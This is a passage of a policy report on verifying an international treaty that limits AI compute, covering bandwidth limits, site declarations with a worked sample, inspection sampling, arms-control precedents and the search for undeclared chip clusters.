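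**Missing or sealed ports** are a simpler option. The operator removes the fast network cards and leaves one slow connection. A common 1 Gb/s Ethernet port is too fast, since it carries up to 125 MB/s, 125 times the proposed limit. An old type of Ethernet runs at 10 Mb/s, or 1.25 MB/s, which is about right. Inspectors could easily recognise such hardware, but many modern ports can run at 10 Mb/s and then return to a higher speed, so the treaty would have to require equipment that cannot go faster. Someone could also put a fast card back between inspections.

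**Limits built into chips**, such as the permissions that O'Gara and colleagues describe, would be harder to remove. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the NVIDIA H100 already has counters that measure how much data passes over its fast links and its connection to the rest of the server. But these counters are meant for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

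A treaty that started soon would therefore have to rely on separate devices, with slow ports as a cheap addition. Drafters should apply the limit to every bit on the wire, because an operator could otherwise hide data in the addressing information of each packet. An operator could still send small amounts of hidden data, for example by varying the time between packets, but a second cable or a radio is a much larger risk.

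### Declared and undeclared sites

Rahman rejects slow internet connections as a reason to leave small clusters unmonitored. This doesn't necessarily rule out bandwidth limits, because the two cases differ in how slow the connection is and whether anyone can check it.

An average American connection uploads at 57 Mbit/s, about seven times the proposed limit of 1 MB/s, and can send a 13.4 GB update in about half an hour. The owner of an undeclared site can also buy a faster connection, add a second one, or move the chips, and inspectors who don't know about the site can't prevent this. At a declared site, inspectors can install a device on the line, search for other lines, and switch the chips off if the operator won't cooperate.

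Rahman's results are still a warning about declared sites, because the same training methods work there. A limit only seven times stricter than a home connection leaves little room for further progress in compression. To keep the rule effective, the treaty body would need the power to lower the limit when researchers publish better methods, but it could go no lower than users' own traffic allows.

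### Reasons for doubt

Bandwidth limits work only as long as training needs far more communication than serving, which may not always be true. Training updates contain much redundant information, and no one knows how far developers could compress them. Developers might also use separate groups of chips to train on different subjects and combine the results only occasionally. Companies had little reason to pursue these methods while they could build fast networks, but a treaty would give violators a strong one. If AI systems could do much of the research, progress might be too fast for a treaty body to follow.

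Serving may also need more communication in future. VIAVI, a company that sells network testing equipment, reports that large inference services need increasingly fast connections between racks, partly because providers use separate machines to process prompts and generate answers. The first group has to send each prompt's key-value cache to the second. For DeepSeek-V3, the cache for a prompt of 8,192 tokens is about 576 MB. At 1 MB/s, sending it to another pod would take nearly ten minutes, and sending the cache for a 142,000-token agent session would take almost three hours. Providers would therefore have to fit both kinds of machine inside each pod. The size cap and the bandwidth limit have to be set together, because a cap too low to fit both kinds would force operators to ask for faster links.

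Reinforcement learning is the most immediate problem. Pods could generate attempts at tasks and send them as text to a hidden site, which would use them to update the model. The text would be no larger than ordinary answers, so a counter could not distinguish the two. If the work were divided as it was in INTELLECT-2, the hidden site would need only about a fifth of the total computing power.

The hidden site would have to return the updated model to the pods from time to time. At 1 MB/s, a complete set of weights would take nearly eight days to arrive. But some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. An addition of 1 GB would arrive in 17 minutes, and reinforcement learning can work with much longer delays. Scher and Thiergart also point out that developers may eventually use most of their computing power to generate training text with models, which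 a bandwidth limit would not prevent either.

To catch this, inspectors would have to check the text the pods produce. In Cankaya's design, network taps record a digital fingerprint of all the traffic, while the operator keeps the full text. Inspectors then rerun the declared model on random samples to see whether it produces the same answers. Text from a secretly updated model would usually fail this test. However, the equipment has to process customers' private requests without revealing them, and small differences between runs can make legitimate answers look suspicious. These checks would be much more complicated than a bandwidth limit, whose main attraction is that inspectors can enforce it without knowing what the chips are doing.

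## Declaring the sites

To enforce size caps and bandwidth limits at a site, inspectors need to know what is supposed to be there. A treaty would therefore require each site's operator to declare in writing its hardware, its connections and the work it does. The declaration would commit the operator to exact figures, which inspectors could check against the equipment in the room, the electricity meter and the chip maker's sales records.

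### What to declare

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each government would send the treaty's technical body a register of its covered clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers "where available", and the links between them. The technical body could also require operators to declare what the chips are doing. A site under a cluster cap needs to declare more, because whether it is legal may also depend on its memory, the speed of its ports and the lines that leave the building.

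| Item | Violation it helps expose |
|---|---|
| Location | Chips in an unlisted building, or sites closer together than the treaty allows |
| Owner and operator | One company's holdings divided among several names |
| Chip types and serial numbers | Smuggled chips, or the same chips shown to inspectors at two sites |
| Memory | A site that can train a larger model than its speed suggests |
| Network equipment and port speeds | Fast connections ready for later use |
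| Wiring diagram | Two pods joined into one |
| External links | A second line that bypasses the bandwidth limit |
| Power capacity | Room for hidden chips |
| Models served | A model that somebody trained or altered illegally |
| Tokens served | Chips that are training while the operator claims they are serving |

The form should list empty ports as well as those in use, because a technician could plug a cable into an empty port in minutes. It should also list chips without readable serial numbers, and the treaty body could attach its own tags to them.

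For each model, the operator can declare a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the weights file. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so inspectors can check it against a list of permitted models without seeing the weights.

### A sample declaration

The following declaration is for an invented company that serves DeepSeek-R1 from one GB200 rack. It covers 90 days.

| Item | Declared |
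|---|---|
| Location | Unit 4, Mill Lane, Northfield, with map coordinates |
| Owner and operator | Northfield Holdings owns the chips; Northfield Serving runs them |
| Chips | 72 Blackwell chips in 18 trays of four, with a list of 72 serial numbers |
| Computing speed | 162,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits (164 H100-equivalents) |
| Accelerator memory | 13,824 GB |
| Network equipment | One switch with 24 ports of 1 Gb/s |
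| Wiring | 18 ports to the trays, one to a management computer, one to the bandwidth limiter, four sealed |
| External links | One line, 10 Mb/s in each direction |
| Power | 170 kW supply; 260 MWh used |
| Model served | DeepSeek-R1, 671 GB at 8 bits, with its fingerprint |
| Tokens served | 2.0 trillion read, 0.3 trillion written |
| External traffic | 4.6 TB in, 0.9 TB out |

Shan and colleagues estimate that the 72 chips need about 156 kW at full load. The 170 kW supply leaves room for about six more. A 400 kW supply would leave room for more than a hundred more, and an inspector would want to know why the company had paid for it. The 260 MWh averages 120 kW, or 77% of what the chips need at full load. The electricity company can confirm both the size of the supply and the energy used.

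**Ports and links.** The switch should have 20 cables and four intact seals. The outside line can carry at most 9.7 TB each way in 90 days, so the declared traffic fits. If the operator had reported 12 TB of incoming traffic, there would have to be another line.

At two bytes per token, the text accounts for 4.0 TB of incoming traffic and 0.6 TB of outgoing traffic. The remaining 0.3 TB of outgoing traffic is probably addressing information, but it could hold 22 compressed training updates of 13.4 GB each. That is one every four days, which is too infrequent for any known method of training one model across sites.

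At 10,000 tokens a second per chip, the rack could have handled 5.6 trillion tokens, so the declared work used about 41% of its capacity. In the remaining time, it could have done about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, or 7.5 × 10^23 at 8 bits and 50%. Both training figures are upper estimates, because 10,000 tokens a second is near the highest speed anyone has measured, and a site that answers users quickly would handle fewer tokens a second.

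The figures in this declaration are all consistent with each other, yet the site could have done a fine-tuning run several times larger than the 10^23 FLOP the draft allows. Scher and Thiergart describe a remedy called compute accounting, in which the operator logs what its chips did, inspectors verify parts of the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left unaccounted for to allow a violation. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, this company would have to account for about 92% of its chips' time to rule out a run of 10^23 FLOP.

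Inspectors could also compare the energy that different sites use per token. The sample site used about 0.4 joules per token. If similar racks at other sites used half as much while running the same model under a similar load, the sample site's chips were probably doing other work as well.

A careful operator could invent a full set of figures that agree with each other, so at least some of the figures must come from sources the operator does not control: serial numbers from the chip maker, power readings from the electricity company and traffic counts from the inspectors' own device.

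### From first inventory to retirement

The first inventory would be due within the same 120 days that the draft allows for consolidation. Finding the largest clusters would take days or weeks, and finding the small ones would take longer. Scher and colleagues also consider staged deadlines, such as ten days for sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. Staging would match the work to the number of inspectors available, but it would give a government more time to hide chips held at its smaller sites. A ban on moving chips until the inventory was complete would reduce that risk.

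After the inventory, a government would have to give at least 14 days' notice before anyone moved an AI chip. The technical body would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the government could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

The draft has no separate rule for repairs, so a strict reading would make an operator wait two weeks for every replacement chip from another site. A more workable rule would let operators keep a few declared spares on site, counted towards the cap, and report each exchange within a day or two, giving both chips' serial numbers.

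Governments would update the whole register at least every 90 days. A million H100-equivalents in GB200 racks would fill about 6,100 one-rack sites, so the treaty body would receive an average of 68 site updates a day, plus notices of moves and repairs. Officials could not check them all by hand. Operators would need to use a standard electronic form so software could do the arithmetic and flag unusual entries.

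Updates this frequent would be enough to track hardware. But a rack could reach the draft's training ceiling in 71 days, so inspectors would need more recent information about how it was being used.

Under the draft, a broken or obsolete chip would still count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Nobody could sell or reuse its parts without permission. Without these rules, an operator could report good chips as broken and take them elsewhere.

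### Matching declarations with production

Declarations cannot reveal a site that nobody has declared. But if inspectors know how many chips manufacturers have made, they can look for chips that appear in no declaration. For each type of chip in a country, the records should balance:

chips made or imported − chips exported or destroyed = chips at declared sites + chips in transit or in stock + small exempt holdings + missing chips

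Suppose a country has received a million H100s and exported none. Operators have declared 950,000, dealers and carriers have 20,000, small owners have 15,000, and destruction certificates cover 10,000. The other 5,000 are unaccounted for. An error of half a percent would be acceptable in most inventories, but 5,000 H100s in one cluster could perform 10^24 operations in about six days and 10^25 in about two months, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

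Much smaller gaps matter too. Rahman's cheapest violation of the 10^24 limit needs only 32 H100s. That is 0.003% of a million chips, far too few for any stocktaking to catch. His budget for 10^25 FLOP would buy about 600 at the same price per chip, and finding a gap that small would still take unusually good records.

Records for new chips could be very good, because the draft's article on production would have inspectors track each chip from the factory until an operator installed it in a declared cluster. The tracking would cover memory and processor production, packaging, testing and assembly. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips.

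Inspectors can also check a factory's reported chip output against records of the memory shipped to it. Two or three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and a B200 contains eight stacks of it. If those companies had supplied 8.8 million stacks to a factory that reported making a million B200s, the 800,000 left over would be enough for another 100,000 chips. The factory would have to show inspectors the unused and faulty stacks. Inspectors would need similar records from China, which is building its own supply chain.

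Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. The online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest that governments could use distributors' sales and financial records and interview the technicians who build data centres. These records show the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. The draft requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of small numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues mention formal registration of every sale above one H100-equivalent as a stricter option. They left it out because they expect few loose chips to remain after the inventory, but the figures for small violations are a good reason to include it.

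### Precedents from missiles and chemicals

New START, a nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is the closest model for the paperwork. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, created a shared database of missiles, launchers and bombers, and required each side to notify the other of changes. Inspectors could visit bases to confirm the declared numbers, and could return to sites that a government had removed from the list. The form for a new prototype missile, published by the US Department of Defense, has fields for technical data, a unique identifier, a location with coordinates, and the date of the change.

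Several of its counting rules would also suit chips. A new missile came under the treaty when it first left the factory, so it could not be stored unregulated. Missiles in transit had to arrive within 30 days. A launch canister counted as containing a missile from when it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was fired or removed. A chip treaty could likewise count every closed server as holding as many chips as it can fit, unless the operator opened it.

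According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, New START had a main text, a protocol and technical annexes, all legally binding. A chip treaty could put its declaration form in an annex, separate from the main obligations, since hardware changes every year or two.

The comparison fails on scale. New START allowed each side 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed, while one large hall can hold more than 100,000 chips. Chips are also harder to track, because companies own most AI chips and resell them, and a chip fits in a coat pocket, whereas governments own their missiles and satellites can see many of the launchers. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at a factory gate could concentrate on vehicles big enough to carry a missile, but at a chip factory they would have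 to search bags.

New START also depended on both governments continuing to send data. Russia stopped in 2023, when it suspended its participation. The treaty's only permitted extension ran to 5 February 2026.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to dealing with private industry. Scher and colleagues note that governments declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities under it, and that the United States passed a law in 1998 to make companies comply. A chip treaty would need similar laws, because most chip owners would not be parties to it.

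The Convention also bases duties on quantity. For most of the weapon ingredients in its second list of chemicals, governments must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year, and routine inspections begin above ten tonnes. For its third list, which covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes of production.

Declarations of computing sites could follow the same pattern. The owner of an eight-chip Blackwell server, just above the draft's limit, might give only a location, a name and eight serial numbers, while a one-rack site would complete the whole form. But exemptions are riskier for chips than for chemicals, because ten small clusters can work on one model over the internet, while chemicals at ten plants must be moved before they can be combined. Chips also keep working for years, so one omission from the inventory can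 matter long afterwards.

### Difficult owners

In a rented hall, the landlord could declare the building's power supply and outside lines but may not know what is inside the tenants' servers, so each tenant could send details of its own chips directly to the treaty body. The two sets of figures should agree. If the tenants' equipment accounts for 300 kW and the hall draws 450 kW, something is missing from the declarations.

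**Cloud customers.** A cloud customer decides what the chips do but doesn't own them. A cloud declaration therefore needs to name the customer as well as the owner and the operator, at least when the customer rents more than the registration threshold. If a customer refused to identify its model, inspectors might be unable to verify what the chips were doing, and the draft would then require the operator to switch them off.

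Customers in countries outside the treaty could also rent chips in member countries. The notes on production at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allow this because inspectors would monitor those chips too, but add that the treaty could ban such rentals if necessary.

**Military sites.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies may have more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI, which they will not want to describe. The draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites but does not exempt them from the register. A full exemption would make the register unreliable, since a government could record any number of missing chips as military. A government could declare the chips and keep the work secret, but the other side would need another way to rule out training. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) advises states to keep AI hardware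 away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to enter them.

**University clusters.** The draft has no special rule for universities. Their clusters often run many short experiments for different people, so a list of served models would be almost useless. A log of each job's user, chips and duration would be more informative. Most student projects would fall below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft starts to require reports. Several universities could share one declared facility instead of each needing its own compliance staff.

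**Subsidiaries.** The draft prohibits splitting an existing cluster to escape the limit, but a company could buy separate small sets from the start. If it formed 50 subsidiaries and each put 15 H100s in a different building, no site would exceed the limit and inspectors would have no declaration to check. The 750 chips would be legal as long as nobody networked them, rotated them between sites or used them for forbidden training.

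A second threshold based on ownership would close this gap. Anyone who controlled more than 16 H100-equivalents in total, directly or through other companies, would have to list all of them, even if each site remained exempt from other duties. Sales records could help enforce this, because subsidiaries often share an address, a director or a bank account. It would be much less effective against a government that used companies with no visible connection, since that government would also run the company register.

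### Secrecy

Detailed declarations also create risks. A list of coordinates would help anyone planning an attack or a theft. A wiring diagram might reveal how a company gets more from its hardware, and the number of tokens served would show competitors how well its products are selling. With more sites, more people would handle the information, making leaks more likely.

New START dealt with this by separating public from confidential information. Either government could publish the total numbers of weapons, but neither could release coordinates, unique identifiers or site diagrams unless both agreed. A chip treaty could make each country's total in H100-equivalents public and restrict the site files to the treaty body. For less sensitive plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention instead has governments report production of chemicals on its third list in broad ranges, such as 30 to 200 tonnes.

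The published summary could give ranges, but the confidential form would need exact figures. If the Northfield company had reported between one and five trillion tokens, no one could have told whether its chips were almost fully occupied or more than 80% idle. Serial numbers, ports, outside lines and power must also be exact. Operators could keep the wiring diagram on site, where inspectors would read it without taking a copy. To stop operators from redrawing it before a visit, the treaty body would hold a digital fingerprint of the diagram.

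The hardest information to share is what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues assume that intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover it. They propose a data centre, checked by both sides, that can run tests on confidential records without revealing them. Nobody has built one yet. An operator could send its detailed logs there, and the other government would learn only whether they matched the declaration. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. A treaty that began sooner could still require exact declarations of hardware, power and outside connections, which would not reveal what users ask or what the model answers.

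## Inspecting declared sites and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors could check most of a small site's declaration in a single visit. At the invented Northfield site, which serves DeepSeek-R1 from one GB200 rack, they would count 72 chips, follow 20 cables and read two meters. Undeclared chips are much harder to find, because inspectors have no list to start from and a small site looks like any other computer room.

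### A visit to one rack

The inspectors would start outside the building, noting every power and telecommunications line that enters it and following each one to its end. Northfield declared a 170 kW supply and one 10 Mb/s line. A second line might belong to a neighbour or a burglar alarm, but the operator would have to show the inspectors where it goes.

Inspectors inside a site would have to open some trays to count the chips, because the front of a tray does not show how many it holds. Opening a tray interrupts the service. New START's inspectors had a similar problem with warheads. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the host first stated the number of warheads on each missile at the base, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at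 a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were.

A chip treaty could copy this by having the operator declare what each of the 18 trays contains and letting the inspectors choose which to open. If six trays differed from the declaration, opening six at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one tray differed, the chance would be 33%, so the inspectors should open all 18 every few visits.

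Inspectors would compare each chip's serial number with the declaration, the manufacturer's records and the lists from other sites. Labels alone are weak evidence, so inspectors should also read the number stored in the chip, preferably with their own computer.

The draft agreement calls for governments to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. According to the notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, mixing them could make monitoring harder, but the burden of separating them may outweigh the benefit. Separation would save a lot of time at a one-rack site, where any other server in the room would otherwise need an explanation.

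The inspectors would then trace all 20 cables, compare them with the wiring diagram, and check the four seals on the unused ports. They would record the highest speed each port can reach, whatever speed the operator has set.

Northfield's electricity use of 260 MWh over 90 days would not rule out a few extra chips. Eight more Blackwell chips running constantly would use about 37 MWh, or 14% of the total, and a busy quarter could also explain that much. It would be better to have the operator switch off the rack for a few minutes while the inspectors watch the building's meter. If the load stays above what the lights and cooling need, other equipment is running.

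Finally, they would compare the traffic meter's readings with the declared 4.6 TB in and 0.9 TB out, and check the fingerprint of the model on the site's disks.

A site could pass all these checks while breaking the treaty. A single rack could train a forbidden model without any new hardware, and could reach the draft's ceiling in 71 days. To detect that, inspectors would have to examine the operator's logs and rerun some of the work.

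### Between visits

Instruments that run all the time can fill some of the gaps a visit leaves.

| Check during the visit | What it can miss | What an instrument adds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Chips kept somewhere else | Cameras show whether anyone moves hardware in or out |
| Match serial numbers | A chip that leaves the next day | Future chips might report their own location |
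| Trace the cables | A cable that someone adds later, or a radio link | Cameras show whether anyone touches the rack |
| Check ports and seals | When somebody broke a seal | An electronic seal records the time |
| Read the power meter | Extra chips that are switched off | A continuous record shows when the load changes |
| Read the traffic meter | Data that travels by another route | The bandwidth device raises an alarm at the limit |
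| Check the model's fingerprint | A different model that ran last week | Stored samples of traffic let inspectors rerun the work |

Scher and Thiergart see cameras mainly as a way to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. They are less hopeful about power records, because they think inspectors would probably struggle to tell what a chip was doing from its power use if a government was trying to mislead them. It would help if the operator briefly let inspectors see its code, because they could then record how much power known jobs use and compare later readings with those records.

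Instruments also have to be monitored and repaired. With two cameras at each of 62,500 sites, the treaty body would receive 125,000 video feeds, far more than people could watch, so software would have to pick out the moments when somebody approaches a rack. If one site in a hundred lost an instrument each month, technicians would make 7,500 repair visits a year, compared with about 120 for a fleet of 977 larger sites at the same rate.

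### How many sites to visit

If inspectors cannot visit every site, they can choose some at random. Suppose there are N declared sites, d of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit n. The chance that they visit at least one violating site is

chance = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites that are all compliant. The fraction C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n) is the chance that every visit goes to a compliant site. With ten sites, two violators and three visits, the fraction is 56 ÷ 120, so the chance of visiting at least one violator is 53%.

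If 10,240 machines' worth of compute in a fleet of one million H100-equivalents is doing forbidden work, a cap of 16 would spread the fleet across 62,500 sites, 640 of them violating. Inspectors would need about 290 random visits for a 95% chance of reaching at least one violating site. Under a cap of 1,024, the fleet would occupy about 977 sites, ten of them violating, and inspectors would need about 250 visits for the same chance.

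The two answers are close because about 1% of sites are in violation in both cases. When that proportion is small and the fleet is large, the number of inspections needed is roughly three divided by the proportion, however many sites there are. Splitting the fleet into small sites therefore barely weakens random inspection, if the violation is large and the violator uses whole sites.

The result is very different for small violations. The next table gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance.

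| H100-equivalents misused | Violating sites, cap of 16 | Visits, cap of 16 | Violating sites, cap of 1,024 | Visits, cap of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 640 | 290 | 10 | 250 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 2,860 | 1 | 930 |
| 32 | 2 | 48,500 | 1 | 930 |

The last row gives the size of Rahman's cheapest violation of the 10^24 ceiling. Under the lower cap, random visits are almost useless against it. Under the higher cap, inspectors could reach the right building with 930 visits, but they would then have to notice 32 misused chips among 1,024.

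Inspectors also have reasons to visit every site once a year, such as renewing the inventory and servicing the instruments. That takes 62,500 visits under the cap of 16 chips, 64 times the 977 needed under the cap of 1,024. The difference in work is smaller, because a small site has fewer chips to count. If each team worked 200 days a year and needed half a day for a site of 16 chips and two days for a site of 1,024, visiting every site would take about 156 teams under the lower cap and ten under the higher one.

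Inspections with a 95% chance of reaching a violating site within a year may still be too slow. A single cluster of 10,240 H100s would need only 29 days for 10^25 FLOP. If the inspectors spread their 290 visits evenly over the year, they would make about 23 in that time, with only about a 21% chance of reaching a violating site. Small sites with slow links would take longer. If they lost 85% of their work, as in Rahman's worst case, the same run would take about 190 days, and the inspectors would have a nearly 80% chance of reaching a violating site before the run ended.

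### When inspectors miss what is there

The formula gives the chance of visiting a violating site, but the inspectors also have to recognise the violation. If they recognise it only half the time, 290 visits under the cap of 16 give a 78% chance of catching at least one violator, and 250 visits under the cap of 1,024 give about 75%. Restoring the chance to 95% takes about twice as many visits.

| Chance of recognising a violation on each visit | Visits needed, cap of 16 | Visits needed, cap of 1,024 |
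|---|---|---|
| 100% | 290 | 250 |
| 50% | 580 | 500 |
| 10% | 2,900 | 2,800 |

The 2,800 visits in the last row amount to almost three rounds of the 977 sites. Visiting each site once would give inspectors only a 65% chance of spotting a violation, because they would have ten opportunities to do so.

These figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. If the same weakness in the procedure hid the violation at every site, inspectors could visit all 640 without finding it. The chance of recognizing a violation also depends on what kind it is. Inspectors would probably notice an extra rack but miss a permitted rack being used on its own to train a model.

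Harack and colleagues recommend combining verification methods because each has its own weaknesses. If checking the hardware exposes half of all violations, and checking the logs independently exposes half of the rest, the two together would expose 75%. The number of visits needed under the cap of 16 would then fall from 580 to about 390.

Operators must not be able to predict which sites inspectors will choose. Short notice helps, as does the draft's rule that a government must announce any ordinary move of chips 14 days ahead. If inspectors gave one day's notice, an operator that then moved its chips without claiming an emergency would be breaking the treaty.

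### Earlier inspection quotas

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were for bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were for places with only non-deployed weapons, such as storage sites and repair plants. Both sides used all 18 in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*.

A chip treaty with that quota would be weak, because eighteen random visits to the fleet of a million H100-equivalents would have about a 17% chance of reaching a violating site under either cap. The quota was adequate for missiles because there were few sites to visit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 35 Russian sites, so American inspectors could make about one visit a year for every two sites. At the same rate, a chip treaty would need roughly 32,000 visits a year under the cap of 16 and 500 under the cap of 1,024.

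The earlier START I treaty allowed 28 inspections for 70 sites. New START's negotiators could accept fewer partly because inspectors could now learn in one visit to a base what had previously taken two. Chip inspectors could similarly save time by checking the hardware, network and logs on one trip.

New START (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) provides for visits to declared bases, other listed facilities and places that a government had previously declared. It gives neither side a right to enter an undeclared building on suspicion, so Rahman is wrong to cite it as a precedent for challenge inspections. Rahman also writes that these inspections took place 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022, but both governments suspended the treaty's visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, as the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* notes.

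New START went without inspections for its last six years, until it expired in February 2026. NTI's *The End of New START* reports that the United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused.

During those years, the United States could use satellites and other national intelligence to rule out a large Russian violation but not a small one, which is useful evidence for a chip treaty. The State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but it could not rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads for part of the year. To check for a small violation, the United States needed the declarations and visits that Russia was withholding. The State Department adds that even full inspections would have left some doubt about the exact number. It also argues that the risk of exposure discourages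 governments from filing false figures, a benefit that the sampling formula leaves out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is closer in scale. Before the pandemic, its inspectors made around 240 visits a year to industrial plants worldwide, close to the 250 to 290 in the worked example. But the Convention also limits yearly visits to each country. For plants that make chemicals on its third list, and for most other declared chemical plants, the limit is three visits plus 5% of the country's sites, up to a maximum of 20. If one country held the whole fleet in the example, inspectors could visit only 20 sites under either limit, and would have about a 19% chance of reaching a violator. A chip treaty should set its quota as a percentage of sites, or in H100-equivalents, with no fixed maximum.

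### How small a site can governments find?

Inspectors cannot find undeclared sites by sampling at random from a list of declared ones. If a country had a million commercial buildings and ten of them contained undeclared clusters, inspectors making 290 random visits, a number that works well for declared sites, would have about a 0.3% chance of reaching one. They therefore need a reason to visit a particular building.

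The largest sites are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and many are already public knowledge, according to the notes at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. For each size of site, the table gives the drafters' judgement, the power the site would draw at about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and the time it would need to reach the draft's training ceiling at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation.

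| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Prospect of finding it | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably possible | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | 29 days |
| 100 | 100 kW | May be quite difficult | 10 months |
| 16 | 16 kW | Difficult | 5 years |

The uncertain range is a serious problem for the draft because a site of 1,000 H100s, which the drafters are not sure anyone could find, would reach the ceiling in a month. These judgements also come from people who favour the agreement and who cite no trial in which anyone searched for sites of a known size.

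For clusters of fewer than about 10,000 chips, the notes rely on governments' domestic powers. A government can check sales records, question technicians, require owners to report their clusters, and send the police if it suspects smuggling. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so even a purchase that small should leave an invoice and a bank transfer. Inspectors from the treaty's technical body would oversee the search.

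These methods work best against a company or a criminal group. A government that wanted a secret project would control the police, the company records and the officials who question the technicians. The notes describe this as a significant challenge and suggest foreign intelligence and challenge inspections for additional assurance. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite imagery and spying, from cooperative verification, which needs the other state's help. Unilateral methods keep working when a government stops cooperating, but they reveal little about what a computer is doing.

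The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. A chip treaty could likewise begin with the sites that governments can find and lower the threshold as they get better at searching. The comparison is imperfect because many small clusters can train one model together, whereas many small underground tests do not add up to a large one.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend concentrating on the chips, which governments can track from the factory, instead of searching for secret buildings. Searching for buildings would also be of little use if distributed training let many ordinary-looking sites work as one cluster.

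### Which countermeasures work best

Rahman rated six measures for countering an organisation that trains a model across many unregistered sites. He distinguished between government and non-government evaders in his ratings, and "burden" means what a measure imposes on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location verification | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
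| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

He rates nothing as highly effective against a government. The ratings are his own judgement, and no experiment supports them, but his reasons are specific enough to examine.

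He favours the registry because distributed training takes more chips than a single cluster would, so an evader has more chips to hide. The rating of "high" also assumes that inspectors can verify a chip's location remotely. If they could, a large group of chips that stopped responding would itself be a warning. But most chips now in use have no such feature, and Rahman accepts that this gap will last as long as those chips do. Future chips would each use a secret key to confirm their identity, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Until the feature exists, a registry is only a set of records that inspectors have to check by hand, and "medium" would be a fairer rating.

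Whistleblower programmes could start immediately, because they need no new hardware. Rahman bases his proposal on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. He reports that the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. A treaty would need to extend such rewards to people who report forbidden training.

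The value of such a programme depends on how many people know about the violation. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and that nobody could be sure every technician would stay silent. Rahman's later estimates are far lower, at 4,706 sites to reach 10^26 FLOP, 34 to reach 10^25 and two to reach 10^24. Suppose two people at each site understood what was going on, and each had a 1% chance per year of reporting it. Over two years, the chance of a report would be nearly 100% for 4,706 sites, 75% for 34 sites and 8% for two. MIRI's argument is therefore convincing for a very large run but weak for the smallest violations of its own draft.

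Rahman's rating falls from high to low when the evader is a government, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in a secret state project abroad. Informants in an authoritarian country may also have nobody safe to tell. A treaty could help by offering asylum and a way to contact inspectors directly, but inspectors would need to be free to meet people without an official present.

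The memory threshold makes an evader use more sites, which requires more purchases and more staff. The registry and the whistleblower programme are then more likely to expose the evader, though the threshold cannot do so by itself.

Rahman rejects bandwidth limits in this setting because they would have to apply to ordinary internet customers as well as declared pods. He also rejects traffic monitoring, mainly because encryption hides the content and the traffic volume does not stand out.

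Outside the table, he recommends ordinary financial investigation. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and governments could look for the same pattern in chip purchases. He estimates that the hardware for a secret run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would cost $441 million, which a private company would struggle to spend without attracting attention, but the $1.6 million needed for 10^24 FLOP is an unremarkable sum for a technology firm.

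### Challenge inspections

A tip, a strange purchase or a gap in the chip records gives inspectors a place to look, but they still need the right to enter. MIRI would let the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, inspect suspected sites and make random visits. Visits based on suspicion matter far more for finding undeclared sites, because almost no building chosen at random would contain a hidden cluster.

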